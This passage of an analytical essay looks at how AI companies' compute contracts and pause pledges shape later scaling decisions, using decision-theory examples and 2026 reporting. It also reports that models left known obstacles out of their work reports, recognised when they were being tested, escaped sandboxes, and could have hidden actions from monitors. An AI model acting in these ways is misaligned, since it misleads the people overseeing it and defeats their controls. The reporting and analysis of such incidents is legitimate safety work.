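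How GPT-6.2 Astra reports its own work is more troubling. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the two models. Both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what people want. But they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave inaccurate accounts of its work. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in one respect reports less fully than GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released. This raises the question of whether OpenAI lowered its standard for release.

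It may not have. The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra could be milder than the one in GPT-6.1 Astra, and failing to mention an obstacle is different from misreporting what one has done. Mowshowitz and Infobae report comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, which can't show how the new model compares with the one OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a good test result is weaker evidence that it meets any standard.

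Even if OpenAI had lowered its standard for release, that wouldn't prove dynamic inconsistency. A finished GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't an option in September, so OpenAI can't have rejected it then. We would have to compare more general options, such as releasing a model that omits obstacles this often. Suppose OpenAI would have rejected that option in September and accepted it in November, having learned nothing that justified the change. The inconsistency would be fallacious, because OpenAI could still have held the model back, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also be fallible if by November OpenAI was no longer willing to hold such a model back, but we can't determine that from a record of its releases.

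## What do compute contracts and pause pledges do to later scaling decisions?

An AI company has to secure the computing power, or compute, to train a model long before deciding whether to release it. Companies that are scaling, or training more capable models with more compute, often sign contracts for it years ahead. Some also say in advance when they would stop scaling. Either kind of promise can lead a company to do something it would once have rejected, but that alone doesn't make the company inconsistent.

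### A purchase that can't be undone

Suppose a year's compute costs 80 and training a model with it yields 50. A developer ends up at 0 if it doesn't buy the compute, −30 if it buys and trains, and −80 if it buys and leaves the machines idle. With all three options open, it would choose not to buy. Once it has bought, it can only train or leave the machines idle, so it trains.

Training was unacceptable at the start but is acceptable now because the only option that was optimal at the first stage is no longer available. Training is therefore a second-best choice, and the developer's ranking of the three outcomes has not changed.

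The developer may have had a good reason to buy. If it expected training to yield 120, buying and training would have left it 40 ahead. When it learns that the yield is only 50, it regrets the purchase but trains anyway, as a full plan would have specified. Training adds 50 whatever the developer has already paid, so going ahead is not a sunk-cost mistake.

If the developer had the right to cancel for a fee of 20, it would cancel and lose 20 instead of 30. If the fee were above 30, it would still train.

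### Fast scaling after an agreement lapses

A case is fallacious only if the option that was originally best is still available. In an invented example, a developer can join an agreement under which it and its rivals all scale fast and admit outside inspectors (J), scale fast without an agreement (F), or scale slowly on its own (S). J is better than F because it is just as fast and safer. But the developer can't rank S against either, because scaling slowly lowers the risk but gives up revenue and influence.

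At the start it would accept J or S. It leans towards S and lets the deadline for joining the agreement pass. Then

C(M) = {J, S}, N = {F, S}, C(N) = {F, S}.

Slow scaling is still acceptable, but no remaining option is better than F, so fast scaling is now acceptable too. The inconsistency is purely fallacious. If the developer now scales fast, it does so without inspectors, although it could have scaled just as fast with them.

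It matters who ended the agreement. If the rivals had unexpectedly pulled out, the developer would have had new information. It might already have planned to consider fast scaling in that event, and accepting F would then fit its plan. In the example it has no such excuse, because it knew about the deadline and let it pass.

A compute contract can hide the difference from outsiders. Suppose the developer signs for enough compute to scale fast while still leaning towards S. It can still go slowly, but only while paying for capacity it doesn't use, and it may rank that below F even though it couldn't rank S itself below F. It then accepts only F. This outcome is second best, because J and the original S are no longer available. The two developers now look alike, since each talked of going slowly and then went fast.

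### Justifying an earlier purchase

People sometimes continue because of what they have already spent, even when the next step loses money. In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021) attribute such sunk-cost effects to a desire to justify past choices.

In their model, a person takes an action a₁, learns the state of the world s, and then chooses a second action a₂ together with a rationale v. A rationale is a set of preferences or beliefs that she could plausibly adopt. She maximises

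(1 − γ) · u(a₁, a₂, s) + γ · [v(a₁, a₂, s) − max v(â₁, â₂, s)].

Here u is the value of the outcome by her ordinary preferences, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on justifying herself. The maximum is taken over every course of action that was open to her, including those she passed up at the first stage. The bracketed term is zero if her actions look best under the rationale, and negative otherwise.

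In their example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game and wakes up to a snowstorm. The game is worth 180 to him and the drive costs him 200, so going leaves him at −120 and staying home at −100. If γ is zero, he stays home. But if he persuades himself that the game is worth at least 300, buying the ticket and going seems to have been right all along. Going then scores −120(1 − γ) and staying scores −100, so he goes if γ is above 1/6. With a free ticket, he would have no mistake to justify and would stay home.

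The developer above doesn't need a rationale, because training is its best remaining option. But suppose training also costs 60 for electricity and staff. Buying and training would leave it at −90, while buying and idling would leave it at −80. A developer that wants to justify its purchase can tell itself that the model will yield 140 or more. It then trains if γ is above 1/9.

| | Compute bought, no running cost | Compute bought, running cost of 60 |
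|---|---|---|
| Train | −30 | −90 |
| Idle | −80 | −80 |
| Choice if γ = 0 | Train | Idle |
| Choice if γ is above 1/9 | Train | Train |

Only the right-hand column shows a sunk-cost effect, which can also produce dynamic inconsistency. Suppose that before buying, the developer thought the yield might be 200 or 50, and planned to idle if it was 50. The yield turns out to be 50, but the developer trains anyway. The case is both fallible and fallacious, because the developer had planned for this outcome and could still have idled.

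A developer that foresees this will be more reluctant to buy. A yield of 200 would leave it 60 ahead. Buying would be worthwhile with a chance of good news above about 57% if the developer could trust itself to idle after bad news, but the chance has to be above 60% if it knows it will train regardless.

The student with an exam kept to her plan because she still counted the option she had given up. Counting a forgone option has the opposite effect on the developer, which breaks its plan because it still compares itself with a developer that never bought the compute. Under the theory, a new chief executive who inherited the contract would have no purchase of their own to defend and would leave the machines idle.

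Some evidence supports that prediction. Eyster and colleagues cite a study by Guenzel of companies whose acquisitions ended up costing more for unrelated reasons. The higher cost made the companies less willing to sell what they had bought, but this effect was much weaker if the chief executive who had led the purchase had left. A laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen also found stronger sunk-cost effects among people who had made the first investment themselves.

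The idea that people want to justify their earlier decisions fits these findings better than the idea that they treat high past spending as a sign that they once had good reasons. A price that rises after the decision can't be such a sign. Several studies, however, have found no sunk-cost effect at all.

Eyster and colleagues also apply the formula to organisations. A manager whose pay depends on past decisions, but who can influence how the company judges them, has the same incentives as Bob. An executive who signed a large compute contract may be in that position. The profits from future AI models are uncertain enough to allow an optimistic rationale, whereas nobody can convince himself that losing $120 is better than losing $100. Conversely, under the theory's conditions, an executive who bought too little compute would tend to understate what more training could bring.

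### How binding the contracts are

Four companies that build data centres have the largest spending plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares their forecasts of capital spending for 2026, in billions of dollars.

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
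| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

These are forecasts, and the companies have revised them. But by the end of September they had spent over $515 billion, and that money is sunk. Microsoft blamed its October cut on late deliveries of capacity from other firms, so the cut is not a sign of second thoughts about scaling.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute under long contracts. A stock-news blog's tally, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. These are face values over the life of the contracts, not forecasts of annual spending. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel the contracts that make up $688 billion of this total. Oracle said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded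 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), but that doesn't show whether OpenAI could cancel it.

More is known about Anthropic, which published a prospectus on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in contracts, about two-thirds of it non-cancelable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can still end each of these contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

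The Amazon contract runs to April 2036. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that, under another set of deals, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived.

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from at least $417 billion, in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, to about $901 billion, in AIStockWire's reading of a later filing. The higher totals include leases and payments that depend on conditions such as delivery. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier draft, that Anthropic would owe about 80% of at least $518 billion whether or not it used the compute.

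Anthropic has committed to billions in compute, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. At the higher pace of the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, they would cost about one and a half times its annual revenue.

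Buyers sometimes get out of contracts or change them. In November, The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* carried a report that Microsoft had declined to renew a contract for Oracle machines with older chips. Microsoft could let the contract expire rather than break it, which shows the option value of a shorter term. It also asked another supplier, IREN, to redesign a network, and IREN delayed some deliveries as a result. Anthropic's renegotiations have instead increased its commitments. By AIStockWire's count, Anthropic signed or amended $245 billion in contracts between June and October.

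### What a fixed bill does to a pause

In the earlier example, the developer's compute costs 80 and its training yields 50, with no running cost. Suppose its safeguards aren't ready, so training would also do harm that the developer counts as a loss of 20. If it pays only for the compute it uses, training leaves it at −50 and pausing at 0, so it pauses. If it owes the 80 regardless, training still leaves it at −50 but pausing leaves it at −80, so it trains.

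The developer owes the same bill whether it trains or pauses, so the bill is no reason to train. But before the contract, the developer could save 80 by pausing, and now it can't.

Pausing becomes more attractive if the machines have another use. If the developer could earn 40 by using them to serve customers with existing models, pausing would leave it at −40, which is better than training. Anthropic may be in this position. Tom's Hardware reports that the company treats its compute as a single pool for training and for serving customers, who want more than it can supply. Pausing training would then free capacity that it could sell, as long as demand stays high.

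Without such a use, even a short pause would be expensive. If Anthropic left only the SpaceXAI machines idle for 11 days, it would still pay about $1.1 billion for them at the full rate. It could afford that, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A long pause would be harder to afford, especially if revenue fell at the same time. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

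A developer that intends to keep a pause pledge could pay more for a compute contract it can cancel. Suppose training yields 120 if the safeguards are ready, and the developer must otherwise pause for the whole term. A fixed contract costs 80, while another costs 100 but can be cancelled for free. The cancellable contract has the lower expected cost if the chance of having to pause is above 20%. It also makes the pledge easier to keep, because pausing saves the developer 100 instead of nothing.

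### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle models with dangerous capabilities. The policy used to include a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026.

Like the firm's threat of a price war, the pledge was an instruction for a situation that might never arise, so we should compare Anthropic's instructions with and without it. Under the pledge, if its safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic would accept only a pause. Without the pledge, it may also accept carrying on. It doesn't seem to have ruled out pausing, since The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If Anthropic still accepts a pause in the situation the pledge covered, and nothing else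 has changed, the inconsistency is purely fallacious.

But other things may have changed. The four questions about a change of course give different verdicts depending on why Anthropic dropped the pledge.

Anthropic's switch to the weaker rule is consistent if it would have written that rule from the start had it known what it has since learned. It might have learned that a pause would reduce the danger less than it had thought, or that nobody could define "adequate" clearly enough.

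The behaviour of rivals is a more likely reason, judging by what Anthropic told investors in October. It warned, in a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak, that its safety measures might put it at a disadvantage against rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If Anthropic originally wanted a pause that rivals would match, and they won't match it, then that option is gone, and both pausing alone and carrying on would be second best.

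But Anthropic could always pause alone. If it once found that acceptable whatever its rivals did, its original optimum is still available. Competition is not a new fact either, since Anthropic had rivals when it made the pledge. A defender could fairly reply that Anthropic could know it had rivals without knowing how fast they would move or whether they would copy its rules. That reply depends on what Anthropic has learned about them since the pledge.

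A change of aims would be harder to excuse. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The dates don't fit well with the idea that compute contracts forced Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. It agreed the Amazon deal in April and the SpaceXAI deals between May and October, all after dropping the pledge. But it may have foreseen these deals, and a company with a firm pledge to pause would have had more reason to insist on a right to cancel them.

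The prospectus was written for investors eight months after the decision, so it is weak evidence about that decision. But it does show one source of fallacious inconsistency. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the long-term benefit of humanity. A duty to balance such different aims can easily leave pausing and carrying on unranked.

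Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its pause pledge the way Amazon can enforce a contract with it. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, so the pledge removed none of its later options and at most made continuing to scale more embarrassing.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 and resumed both times. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

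The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Stopping and restarting within 11 days is easier to defend than dropping one pledge, though it may look more erratic. OpenAI stopped because it had learned that its containment had failed. When it restarted, it was choosing a different option, because the models now trained behind tighter network restrictions and without internet access.

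Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them.

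Outsiders can't fully check this. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

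Because the fixes are unverified, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept to one standard of "safe enough" throughout the pause or relaxed it over time, though this doesn't make the restart inconsistent. OpenAI could have removed that doubt by publishing its restart conditions when it paused and letting METR or Redwood confirm that it had met them. We also can't infer from an 11-day pause what OpenAI would do if repairs took a year and its suppliers still expected payment.
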